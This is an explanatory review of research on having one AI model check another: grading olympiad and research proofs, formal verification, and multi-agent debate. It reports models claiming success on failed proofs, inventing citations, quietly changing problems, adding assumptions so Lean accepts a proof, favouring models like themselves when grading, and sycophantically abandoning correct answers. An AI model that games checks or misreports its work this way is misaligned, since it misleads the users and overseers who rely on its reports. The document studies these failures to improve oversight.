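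A score such as perplexity also requires someone to choose a threshold, and the AUROC doesn't show how many flags will be false. Suppose the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, with the AUROC of 0.727 that cross-model perplexity reached on MMLU. A threshold that catches 80% of errors then also flags about half of the right answers. If 400 of 1,000 answers are wrong, a reviewer reads about 620 flagged answers to find 320 errors, or about two answers per error. If only 50 are wrong, the reviewer reads about 510 to find 40, or almost 13 per error. The same detector therefore takes more work per error when the answering model is more accurate.

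Withholding doubtful answers avoids the review but loses some right answers. In one experiment by Li and colleagues, a system for medical calculations gave no answer when two passes by the same model disagreed. When the researchers let the model answer the withheld questions by another method, without the usual checks, accuracy over all questions rose by 13.9 percentage points for Seed and 4.9 for DeepSeek. Because withheld answers had counted as errors, these gains are the share of all questions that the model could answer correctly but the system had withheld. Two passes can also agree on a wrong answer. On questions about contracts, checking each extracted fact against the source removed a quarter of these errors for DeepSeek.

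Some disagreement between models is only random variation in their verdicts. *Beyond Leaderboards* (Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues, 2026) describes a testbed that the software company EPAM Systems built to compare models on its own applications, including one that translates programs from Oracle databases to PostgreSQL. A model that judged whether translations kept their meaning changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items, even at a temperature of zero. Two copies of that model would therefore disagree on some items. The 1,802 judging calls also cost more than twice as much as translating the files.

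Running a database program is a better way to resolve a conflict about it than getting another opinion. *Does a Self-Learning Migration Agent Learn?* (2026) evaluates an agent that migrates such programs. Grynets and colleagues install each translated unit, run it, and compare the result with recorded output from Oracle. When a case is in dispute, they run it on a real Oracle database. These disputes don't have to involve two language models, but the same test could also resolve a disagreement between models. The check is also stricter than the system's own reports of success. The researchers could show that 108 of 216 units were correct, and the rest may include correct units for which the evidence was incomplete.

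*Beyond Benchmarks*, a study by Lenz Research, which runs a fact-checking platform, had five leading models of 2026 rate claims from the platform's users as true, mostly true, mixed, mostly false or false. All five could search the web. The models disagreed on 632 of 997 claims, or 63%. On 400 of those, however, their verdicts were no more than one step apart on the scale, such as "true" and "mostly true", and two careful people could differ in the same way. All five models agreed 54% of the time when most chose "true", but only 5% of the time when most chose "mostly true", which suggests that the vague categories cause much of the disagreement.

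The time needed for review depends on how much disagreement triggers a check. At ten minutes per claim, a person would need about 105 hours to review every conflict, 39 hours to review only the 232 claims with verdicts at least two steps apart, and less than six hours to review the 34 claims that one model called true and another false. Nobody established the correct verdicts, so Lenz Research can't determine how many of these flags would be false alarms or how many false claims all five models accepted.

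## One model reviewing another's proof: olympiad problems and First Proof

A difference between two models' proofs is much weaker evidence of an error than a difference between their answers to 17 times 24, because both proofs can be correct. In First Proof, a 2026 test on unpublished research problems, one problem was to find what a certain family of numbers counts. Three AI systems gave three different correct answers, and none matched the mathematicians' own. A program that compared the answers would have reported a conflict between every pair.

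Even when two models agree on a conclusion, the checking model has to judge the argument, because a faulty proof can end in a true statement. *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an attempt by Gemini 2.5 Pro to prove that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. The proof relies on the fact that the third side, being a straight line, is the shortest path between its ends. That fact is usually derived from the inequality itself, so the proof is circular. Bad reasoning can also lead to a correct numerical answer. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8% of its score and o3 lost almost 30% when they had to give a valid proof as well as the right final answer.

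### Olympiad proofs in 2025

Reasoning models did badly in early tests of writing olympiad proofs. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave 11 of them the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, four times each. Two experts graded every solution out of 7, for a maximum total of 42. The best model, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6, and seven of the 11 averaged 2 or less. Yet the models almost always claimed success, though in two attempts o3 said that it had no rigorous solution.

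The researchers then had three models grade the same solutions. Each grader received the marking scheme, a verified solution and an example of a graded answer.

| Grader | Average for all 11 models | DeepSeek-R1 (May) | QwQ | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 4.6 | 12.6 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| o4-mini | 9.4 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 11.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 17.5 | 15.2 | 18.8 | 17.1 |
| o3-mini | 18.7 | 18.4 | 23.8 | 19.5 |

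o3-mini gave its own solutions almost 22 times as many points as the experts did. It also ranked QwQ first, though the experts ranked it near the bottom, so subtracting a fixed amount from o3-mini's scores would not have corrected them.

OpenAI's o4-mini gave scores much closer to the experts', but it favoured OpenAI models. Its scores were on average 8.5 points higher than the experts' for the four OpenAI models and 2.8 points higher for the other seven, a bias that Petrov and colleagues found statistically significant. Model judges on multiple-choice tests also favoured models similar to themselves.

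Nearly all of these solutions were bad, so the experiment mostly measured how well the models caught errors. A grader that gave every solution zero would have come closer to the experts' average than any of the three models did.

### Later graders against experts

A few months later, the best models did far better on an easier grading task. For the Open Proof Corpus, 13 people with olympiad experience marked 5,062 proofs by six models only as correct or incorrect. Dekoninck and colleagues then tested models as graders on 292 of these proofs, of which 36% were correct. GPT-5 agreed with the human label on 89.3%, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 85.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 on 70.6% and GPT-4.1 on 61.4%. Rejecting every proof would have given 64% agreement, more than GPT-4.1 achieved.

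Two people grading the same proof agreed 90.4% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, each was wrong on about 5% of proofs, and by the same reasoning GPT-5 was wrong on about 6%. But people and models can both miss a well-hidden gap, and then they agree on a wrong label.

An agreement rate also combines missed errors with false alarms. GPT-5 disagreed with the labels on about 31 of the 292 proofs. If all 31 were missed errors, it accepted 17% of the wrong proofs, and 23% of the proofs it accepted were wrong. If all were false alarms, it rejected 30% of the correct proofs but never accepted a wrong one. A mathematician who wants to build on a result would much prefer the false alarms.

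The corpus supports using a different model as the checker. Three of the four models tested judged their own proofs less accurately than the other models' proofs. o3 judged 76.9% of its own proofs correctly, compared with 83.1% of the whole test set. The blind spot described in *Self-Correction Bench* doesn't explain this, because the models were judging finished proofs, but gaps in knowledge could.

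Showing the judge a correct solution hardly helped. GPT-5's accuracy went from 89.3% to 89.0%, Gemini's fell by 2.7 points and o3's rose by 2.8. Guo and colleagues left reference proofs out of their own test because a valid proof may use a different approach.

They collected 200 proof problems, from middle school to university level, and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge the solutions. To check the judge, they labelled 240 solutions themselves and computed the Matthews correlation coefficient. If the judge accepts a correct proofs and rejects b wrong ones, misses m errors and raises f false alarms, this is

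MCC = (ab − mf) / √((a + m)(a + f)(b + m)(b + f)).

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The coefficient was 0.876 overall and 0.72 for proofs by the first DeepSeek-R1. The lower figure could come from only a few mistakes. If 8 of 60 proofs are correct and the judge makes two mistakes of each kind, it agrees with the labels 93% of the time, but the coefficient is only 0.71. Swapping m and f leaves the formula unchanged, so the coefficient can't be used to tell which kind of mistake a judge makes more often.

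*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) reports missed errors and false alarms separately. Three inexpensive models judged 1,000 olympiad solutions using a correct proof and a marking scheme. When all three had to approve a solution, human graders had also passed 85.5% of the accepted ones, so about one accepted proof in seven contained an error the models missed. When two approvals were enough, the panel accepted 91.2% of the solutions that human graders had passed and raised false alarms on the other 8.8%. Requiring all three approvals raises at least as many false alarms, since every solution with three approvals also has two. Someone who asks a second model to check a new proof has no correct proof or marking scheme to give it, so these figures may be too favourable for that use.

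Graders have also had trouble with university mathematics. *GTBench* (2026) found mostly moderate agreement between a model judge and human experts on graph theory proofs, although the experts also agreed with each other only moderately. The judge seemed to have difficulty with subtle errors in definitions. It put GPT-5's success rate at 82%, and the experts put it at 81%, but they could still have disagreed about individual proofs, because missed errors and false alarms cancel out in the totals.

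### First Proof: two rounds on unpublished problems

Competition problems have known solutions, and many are online. In February 2026, 11 mathematicians published ten lemmas (minor theorems used to prove a larger result) from research they had not yet released. They posted their own proofs encrypted and revealed them nine days later. *First Proof* (2026) limits the test to the last stage of research, when the question is clear and only the proof is missing.

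When the First Proof team tested public models, the models gave a confident proof of every lemma, but only two were correct, according to Howlett (2026) in *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*. OpenAI used unreleased models with feedback from human experts and thought six of its ten proofs were probably right. Mathematicians soon pointed to possible gaps in at least one of them.

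*As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* (Howlett, 2026) reports that by March OpenAI had solved five lemmas and Google DeepMind's system Aletheia six, one of which was in dispute. Together they had solved up to eight, at least partially, so only about three were solved by both. Systems that fail on such different problems could in principle check each other well. But outside groups that connected several public models to look for one another's mistakes solved only one lemma beyond the team's two. Nobody graded this round formally, and the amount of human help varied.

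The second round was stricter. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, ran four systems themselves on ten new problems and recruited 30 experts to referee the results. Three were harnesses built by academic teams, which are programs that call public models many times. The fourth was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a single prompt. Two or three referees read each solution without knowing which system had written it. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. A mathematical error counted as minor if an expert could be trusted to fix it without anyone reviewing the correction.

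| System | Main model | Passed | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot (UCLA) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. ProofCouncil has only nine results because OpenAI's servers returned errors on one problem, and Momus's developers say timeouts corrupted part of its run. The team planned a third round for August to October, but the October 2026 paper *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* describes only the first two.

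### What the referees found

The referees often found that a solution proved the routine parts in great detail but passed quickly over the hardest step, sometimes calling it standard or citing a paper that didn't contain the result. On a geometry problem that no system solved, ChatGPT quoted a theorem that was essentially the one it had to prove. It attributed the theorem to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had set the problem, but that paper contains no such statement.

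On another problem, the models agreed without a valid proof. Several coins each land heads with probability p, and each coin has a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The task was to find every p for which the total weight of the heads is at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights. The condition fails for p = 0.4 with three equal weights, because at least two coins must land heads, which happens with probability 0.352. The mathematicians who set the problem thought every p up to 1/3 might work, but they had a proof only for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶.

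Moonshot and ChatGPT both claimed to prove the whole range up to 1/3. They used two very similar lemmas and attributed them to papers in which the referees couldn't find them. The referees constructed a counterexample to one of Moonshot's lemmas and noted that even a weaker form of one of ChatGPT's would imply a version of an open conjecture. Both systems ran on GPT-5.5 Pro, so a user who compared them would have seen two matching answers, possibly true, but no valid proof of either. ProofCouncil proved much less, covering p = 1/k and part of the family p = 2/k, and its solution passed.

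Checking such texts is slow work even for specialists. The referees debated whether one ProofCouncil solution deserved rejection or major revisions, and spent a long time looking for a way to fill its gap. In a proof about a random process, ChatGPT used a result that holds almost everywhere as if it held everywhere. Abouzaid and colleagues say that a non-expert would have trouble pinpointing this error.

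### Whether a second model reviewed the proofs

At least one participant, ProofCouncil, consulted other models. It mainly used GPT-5.5 Pro but also called GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes the additional models as a "council" that the main model could consult when stuck, and says that academic teams and companies use additional models to check a main model's work.

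Neither account identifies which errors a reviewing model caught or missed. The referees saw only the errors that remained in the final text. In the solution they debated, ProofCouncil presented a crucial claim as known and cited two papers for it. One proves only a special case and the other is irrelevant. The harnesses had tried to check citations, so this error got past whatever check ProofCouncil made, but the report doesn't specify whether Claude or Gemini ever read the passage. The First Proof team published the systems' logs, which might contain the answer.

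ProofCouncil passed two problems that ChatGPT alone failed, and did at least as well on every other problem it completed. It spent $1,025 on those two problems, compared with ChatGPT's $27. Extra spending can't be the whole explanation, because Moonshot spent $1,279 on the same two problems and failed both. Models from other companies may have helped, but the harnesses differ in many other ways, and each system ran only once.

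### Failures that a reviewing model may miss

Mathematicians who set the first-round problems also described the models' errors. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, 2026) derives four types of failure from their comments: invented citations, unjustified premises, problems altered without acknowledgment, and steps that work locally but don't fit together.

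Checks for invented citations are often too shallow, even though an invented citation should be the easiest error to catch, since a reviewer with access to the literature can look it up. The researchers had a program search for the 22 citations in eight proofs by Gemini 2.5 Flash, and it matched 16 by author or title. One match was a paper about gravitational waves that happened to have an author with the cited surname. Even a correct match shows only that a paper exists, so this check would not have caught ProofCouncil citing a real paper for a stronger result than it proves.

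When a proof relies on a premise without justifying it, a reviewer has no source to look up. One of the First Proof problems concerned two probability measures from quantum field theory. Two measures are equivalent if they give probability zero to the same events. Gemini wrote that one of the measures was equivalent to a simpler, well-known one and called this "a fundamental result in constructive field theory". The claim is false in three dimensions, the case in the problem. The rest of the proof follows correctly from it, so a reviewer that only checks whether each line follows from the previous ones would find no error.

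A second model could catch the false premise if it were stronger in the subject, but it might also make the same mistake. Gemini reached the same wrong conclusion in all three attempts, so another copy of Gemini would probably have been a poor reviewer.

Banerjee and Bhattacharjee tested a partial remedy on the eight proofs, all of which contained at least one unjustified premise. A program searched for phrases such as "well-known" and "standard argument", then asked a smaller Gemini model whether the sentence made an important claim without support. The model flagged five sentences in four of the proofs, and all five were real faults. In the other four proofs, the unjustified step contained no such phrase, for example where Gemini applied a real theorem in a setting that its conditions don't cover. The sample is tiny, one person judged what counted as a fault, and the test included no sound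 proofs, so it can't show how often the method would wrongly flag one.

A model can silently change a problem and give a valid proof of the changed version. In the first round, one problem asked for a random process with a given long-run distribution and ruled out trivial constructions that use the distribution to define the process. A model answered with a standard method that uses the distribution in this way. In the second round, Moonshot proved a weaker theorem than the one in Guth's geometry problem. A reviewing model can't detect such a change from the proof alone, so it also needs the original question and has to compare it closely with the statement that was proved.

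Even that comparison can go wrong when the question is faulty. *QEDBENCH* (2026) describes a task that asked for a proof of an "if and only if" statement that was false in one direction. Some solvers pointed this out and gave a counterexample, but model judges took marks off for not following the instructions. For another false statement, human graders gave the supposed proofs zero, while the model judges rewarded them. In both cases the model judges treated the statement as true, which led to a false alarm in the first and a missed error in the second. Karagila's loaded question about his own proof had a similar effect on ChatGPT.

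A mismatch between the steps of a proof is hard to spot because each step can be correct on its own. Every small piece of a Möbius strip has two sides, so one can be painted red and the other blue. The whole strip can't be painted this way, because red meets blue after one trip around the loop. In a First Proof problem about smoothing a surface with corners, a model smoothed the surface near each corner but never showed that the pieces matched where they met. A reviewer who checks the written steps one at a time would miss this omission.

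These judgments about what a reviewer would miss follow from the nature of the failures. Nobody has yet planted all four types in otherwise similar proofs and measured how often current models detect each type.

### What a formal proof settles

A proof assistant such as Lean or Isabelle removes much of this uncertainty. Someone writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program checks that every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and results already proved, so no second model has to judge the proof. If the proof uses an invented lemma or an unjustified premise, or omits the argument that local pieces fit together, the program rejects it unless the missing part is proved or openly added as an assumption.

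Dekoninck and colleagues found in 2025 that models were much worse at writing formal proofs in Lean than proofs in ordinary language. The best specialised model they list solved less than 19% of a set of university competition problems in Lean, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gave correct proofs in ordinary language for almost 83% of the part they tested. A private system that worked in several steps reached 50% in Lean.

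The program can't check whether the formal statement matches what the author meant. In Lean, for example, subtraction of natural numbers never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. A theorem about differences can therefore mean something different from the textbook version. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) looked for such mismatches in collections of formal problems. Models found most of the faulty statements but also flagged many sound ones, so people still had to review the flags.

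The assumptions can be wrong too. Suppose a puzzle states that every multiple of 4 is even, and a model translates this as "every number is even". Lean will then accept a proof that 7 is even. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) tested whether models make such changes to get a proof accepted. This was rare when a model translated and proved in one step. When the two tasks were separate, GPT-5 sometimes added assumptions while proving, and comparing the two stages revealed them. DeepSeek-R1 mistranslated premises at the start, and a second model acting as judge did not detect the errors.

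With formal checking, a reader therefore only has to check the statement, its definitions and any added assumptions. For the Jacobian counterexample, these are three formulas, a determinant and three points. Research problems often depend on much more complicated definitions. In the second round of First Proof, Momus based its solution on a wrong definition, which it had invented, of "proper proximality", a property of certain infinite-dimensional algebras. A proof assistant could have accepted a proof that used the same definition, and only someone who knew the right one would have noticed the error.

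## Letting the disagreeing models argue

When two models disagree and nobody has a formal proof or an answer key, the models can read each other's reasoning and try to settle the question themselves. Researchers call this multi-agent debate. It helps only if models switch from wrong answers to right ones more often than the reverse.

### The standard procedure

Most experiments use a procedure that dates from 2023. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, ran it with three models at a time:

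1. Each model gets only the question and writes an answer with its reasoning.
2. Each model then gets the question again, together with its own answer and the other models' answers. The prompt tells it to examine them all and give "an updated answer". The models reply at the same time, so they can't yet read each other's new answers.
3. The models repeat the second step with the latest answers.
4. The most common final answer counts as the group's answer.

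If two models still disagree after arguing, neither has a majority, so a person or another model has to decide.

One of the test questions is how many guests would make two party venues cost the same. The first charges a flat $200 plus $5 per guest for food, and the second charges $25 per guest with food included. In an invented exchange, one model answers 10, while the other forgets the food, divides 200 by 25 and answers 8. In the next round, the second model reads the first model's equation, 200 + 5g = 25g, and tries both numbers. With 8 guests the venues cost $240 and $200, and with 10 guests they both cost $250. The second model changes its answer to 10, and the first makes the same check and keeps its answer. The models agree on the right answer because each can test both numbers against the question without trusting the other.

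### ChatGPT and the 480 brownies

In an early experiment at Ohio State University, ChatGPT often gave up a correct answer when a second copy argued for a wrong one. Wang, Yue and Sun (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?*, gave ChatGPT problems in mathematics, logic and common sense and kept the ones it solved. They had ChatGPT write a wrong solution to each of these, and a second copy played a user who believed it. They told both copies to work out the correct answer together. After stating their solutions, the copies exchanged messages for two rounds. The researchers ran two conversations for each problem, changing which copy stated its solution first. They counted a failure when the two copies agreed on a wrong answer.

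On 464 school word problems, ChatGPT failed in 36.0% of conversations when it went first and 12.3% when the simulated user did. It failed in at least one of the two conversations on 41.6% of the problems, a share that ranged from 22.8% to 95.9% across all 14 problem sets. GPT-4 did better in a smaller test, failing on 32.0% of the word problems and on 19.0% of a set of logic problems where ChatGPT had failed on 79.2%.

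Uncertainty about the first answer explains little of this. Wang and colleagues sampled nine more solutions to each word problem, and ChatGPT still failed on 35.1% of the problems where all nine were right.

In one recorded conversation, ChatGPT worked on a problem in which Greta bakes 12 brownies, gets 6 from her office and finds another 48 at her surprise party, where 18 are eaten. It correctly calculated that 66 − 18 = 48 were left. The simulated user, whose first answer had been 60, objected that the question asked for "individual brownies", multiplied everything by ten and got 660 − 180 = 480. ChatGPT apologised and agreed. It could have rejected 480 without any new calculation, because Greta never had more than 66 brownies.

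The researchers read 30 of the failed conversations about word problems. In half of them, ChatGPT gave in, as it did here. In another 30%, it argued about a minor point, such as rounding, and missed the main error. In the rest, it misunderstood the user. The researchers suspect that training had rewarded ChatGPT for admitting mistakes it couldn't identify, which would teach it to apologise whenever a user seemed to be correcting it.

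These figures don't show how often ChatGPT persuaded the other copy, because a conversation that ended without agreement also counted as a success.

### Wrong arguments written by models

More recent models also follow wrong suggestions. Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, tested models from eight developers, including ChatGPT 5.4, with and without step-by-step reasoning. The models averaged 59% accuracy on 20 probability problems with counterintuitive answers. The researchers then added a wrong answer to each problem and presented it as the user's own "take".

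| What the prompt added | Average relative fall in accuracy |
|---|---|
| A wrong answer alone | 11% |
| A wrong answer with a justification written by the researchers | 7% |
| A wrong solution that one of the models had written earlier | 34% |

A 34% fall from 59% would leave accuracy at about 39%. Step-by-step reasoning had raised accuracy on the original problems, but it did not clearly protect against the suggestions.

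One of the problems is a variant of the Monty Hall puzzle, in which a contestant picks one of three doors and the host opens another. Here the doors hide a car, an ordinary sheep and a "golden" sheep, which the contestant wants. The host can't tell the sheep apart, randomly opens one of the unpicked doors with a sheep behind it, and reveals the ordinary sheep. If the contestant first picked the golden sheep, the host was certain to show the ordinary one. If the contestant picked the car, the host had a one-half chance of showing it. The first case is therefore twice as likely, and staying wins with probability 2/3. Several models said to switch, which is the famous answer to the original puzzle.

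A model that reads such an answer may accept it because the same familiar pattern would have misled it anyway. This also makes the 34% hard to interpret. The researchers chose the wrong answers for the first two conditions to match typical human mistakes, but the third used mistakes that models had made. Models may have been more likely to accept these answers, however good or bad the arguments were. Showing the models' wrong answers without their justifications would separate the two effects. Avena and colleagues also presented every suggestion as the user's view, so part of the fall comes from sycophancy towards the user. A model might respond differently to the same text if it came from another model.

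### How much debate adds to a vote

Researchers measure what the discussion contributes by comparing the group's final answer with a majority vote on its members' initial answers. Wynn and colleagues did this for ten groups made up of GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and the weaker Mistral 7B. The table gives the accuracy of the vote and then of the debate for five of the groups.

| Group | Common sense | MMLU | Word problems |
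|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT | 75.6% → 74.8% | 81.4% → 82.2% | 94.0% → 94.4% |
| Three Llama | 63.0% → 58.6% | 61.6% → 57.8% | 87.6% → 84.2% |
| One GPT, two Mistral | 62.4% → 59.4% | 65.8% → 58.8% | 90.2% → 87.8% |
| One Llama, two Mistral | 53.4% → 46.8% | 40.0% → 28.0% | 61.0% → 64.8% |
| One of each | 66.6% → 65.4% | 57.8% → 63.4% | 86.8% → 90.2% |

Across ten groups and three tests, debate lowered accuracy in 21 of 30 comparisons. Many of the differences are small enough to be due to chance, since each test used 100 questions, repeated five times. But all ten groups did worse on common sense, while six improved on word problems, probably because a model can check a sum but has little to check when it must decide whether a product that doesn't last is known for "wearing out" or "falling apart".

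Models changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse, and they were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other model shared it. Wynn and colleagues then told the models that they would receive a payoff only for correct answers, but this did not significantly reduce the losses in accuracy.

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) ran a larger comparison with five copies of one model, seven tests and nine combinations of debate format and length. These are the average accuracies.

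| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy alone | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Best of the nine debates | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Vote on the first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |

Debate scored higher than a single copy of the model, but a vote without discussion scored higher still. Qwen's result depends heavily on one arithmetic test, where the vote scored 99% and the debate setup with the best overall average scored 76%. Without that test, that setup and the vote are almost equal for Qwen, at 73.4% and 73.2%, while for Llama the vote stays ahead.

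The researchers also give a mathematical argument for why discussion may add nothing. In their model, each debater keeps a count for every possible answer and gives an answer with a probability equal to its share of the total count, A. After each round, the debater adds one to an answer's count for every debater that gave it, including itself. Suppose n debaters have the same counts and each is right with probability p, so the right answer has a count of Ap. On average, np of the n answers they give will be right. The expected probability that a debater is right in the next round is therefore

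(Ap + np) / (A + n) = p.

A martingale is a sequence whose expected next value equals its present value. A single debate may move the debaters towards or away from the right answer, but on average they are as accurate afterwards as before.

Voting does raise accuracy in this model. If five debaters are each independently right 60% of the time on a yes-or-no question, the majority is right 68.3% of the time. Now suppose each starts with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one, and they hold one round of discussion. Each debater is still right 60% of the time, but the majority is right only 66.7% of the time, because the debaters have all read the same five answers and tend to be wrong together if most of those were wrong.

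The argument's weakness is that it assumes the debaters treat each other's arguments as votes. A valid proof then sways them no more than a bare number does, so the argument leaves out the effect that debate is supposed to have. In the experiments, the average accuracy of the individual copies stayed almost flat from round to round, which fits that assumption, at least for small models.

Choi and colleagues then tried to stop copies from abandoning right answers. One rule kept any right answer once a copy had given it. This raised Qwen's average to about 83% after three or five rounds, but it requires an answer key. A practical version, in which a copy keeps its answer if it matches the majority's, reached 76.3% after two rounds, slightly less than the plain vote. On medical questions, when copies of Qwen played different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, debate scored 84.2% and the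 vote 82.4%.

### From three votes to one

Debate can remove most of the value of agreement as a check, even when it leaves accuracy almost unchanged. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) compared groups of three debating models with a control condition, reflection, in which models reconsider their answers without debating. After twelve rounds, the three debaters were worth 1.02 to 1.07 independent votes, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 under reflection. By the earlier formula for effective votes, the debaters' errors had a correlation of at least 0.9.

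With Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 4 E4B, debate was about one percentage point more accurate than a vote that used the same amount of computation. There was no clear difference with Llama 3.1 8B. But with all three models, debate produced unanimous wrong answers more often than reflection did, by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points. A user who took unanimity as confirmation would have missed these errors.

A model may change its answer just because someone asks again. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) separates this from persuasion by starting every condition from the same first answer. The model then reflects alone as a control, reads only the other models' answers, or reads their reasoning too. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, reasoning accounted for 69% of the influence of incoming messages. But between 48.5% and 65.4% of the changes caused by debate were detectable before the receiving model had written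 any new reasoning, so its written explanation for such a change is poor evidence that it found an error.

### Confidence and stated agreement

The confidence that models state may not show which side is losing a debate. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) tested ten models in 60 debates on policy motions. Each model argued an assigned side in three speeches and privately stated its chance of winning after each one. Only one side can win, so the two sides' chances should average about 50%. The average was 72.9% after the opening speeches and rose to 83.3% by the end. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides finished by putting their own chance of winning at 75% or higher.

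Confidence also rose when models debated copies of themselves, so differences in ability don't explain the rise. Even when the researchers told the models that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, their average confidence rose from 50.0% to 57.1%. Asking models to consider why the opponent might win limited the increase to about three percentage points. These debates had no right answer, and models had to argue for their side whatever its merits, so the results concern confidence in winning, not in a mathematical claim. They still suggest that two models can each become more confident after reading the same objections.

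Models' statements of agreement are also a poor guide to whether they have changed their answers. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had recent models, including three versions of GPT-5.6, discuss 50 political and social questions. When told to use a friendly tone, the models reported strong agreement with the previous speaker in 70.7% to 96.3% of replies, depending on the group. When told to use a hostile tone, they did so in 9.5% to 19.3%. Yet in every group, the models' final choices matched their initial ones in over 90% of comparisons.

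Keeping an opinion isn't an error, so these models were not resisting correction. But the result shows that models' tone can suggest agreement or conflict even when their answers barely change. Newer models may also hold their answers more firmly than GPT-4o mini did, but opinion questions can't show whether that is true in mathematics. Nobody seems to have published a test that measures the accuracy of the leading models of late 2026 after each round of debate.

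### Debate before a judge

The best evidence for debate comes from a different procedure, in which two models argue for opposite answers and a separate judge, either a person or a weaker model, chooses between them. The aim is to supervise systems more capable than the judge. Each debater has to defend its assigned answer, so neither can end the disagreement by giving in. The result depends on whether the judge can recognise the better argument, since one of the answers may be false.

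*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarises earlier experiments of this kind. Debate could beat a single adviser when the judge answered questions about a text that only the debaters could read, because they quoted the relevant passages. The gains were smaller in mathematics, coding and logic. Qian likewise describes the results as mixed when the debaters had no private text. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) mainly claims that answers become more truthful when the debaters are more persuasive. Its transcripts come in two versions with the answers in opposite order, so one can check whether a judge simply prefers the first speaker.

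*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), the most direct recent comparison, records what judges believed before they read the debate. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). With GPT-5.2 as the judge, accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% (p = 0.044), but with Claude Sonnet 4 it fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (p = 0.068). Most settings with model judges showed no gain comparable to the human one. The GPT-5.2 result is only just significant, and a study with many settings will produce some results like it by chance. Sonnet's decline could also be chance. The human result is more encouraging, although people started from a much lower score and so had more room to improve.

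### Stubbornness, sycophancy and the first answers

Both ways of mishandling feedback make a debate less useful, but the damage differs. Suppose two models disagree on 100 questions, and the first is right on 60 and the second on the other 40. If both are stubborn, they still disagree on all 100 after the debate. The evidence should have settled these disagreements, but the user at least still has a warning on every question.

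If the second model always gives in, the two models agree on all 100 answers, and 40 of them are wrong. The user ends up with the first model's answers and loses the disagreement that had exposed those 40 errors, so they are now missed. If the first model always gives in instead, 60 errors are missed.

Most of the damage occurs when the model that is wrong is stubborn and the one that is right is sycophantic, as happened with the brownies. The same model can do either, as Gemma did in the experiment on city latitudes, and neither tendency depends on which answer is right.

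The first answers should therefore come from separate chats, and the user should save them before either model reads the other's. Only these answers can serve as independent evidence, and a vote on them was often at least as accurate as the debate. They also let the user see which model changed its answer. If one model moves from 8 to 10 guests and points to the missing cost of food, the user can check that one step. But if it apologizes and changes its answer without giving a reason that proves correct when checked, the user still has to resolve the original disagreement using another source.

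A final answer alone can leave out even more, including the models' initial disagreement. The two copies of ChatGPT that agreed on 480 brownies had started with 48 and 60.
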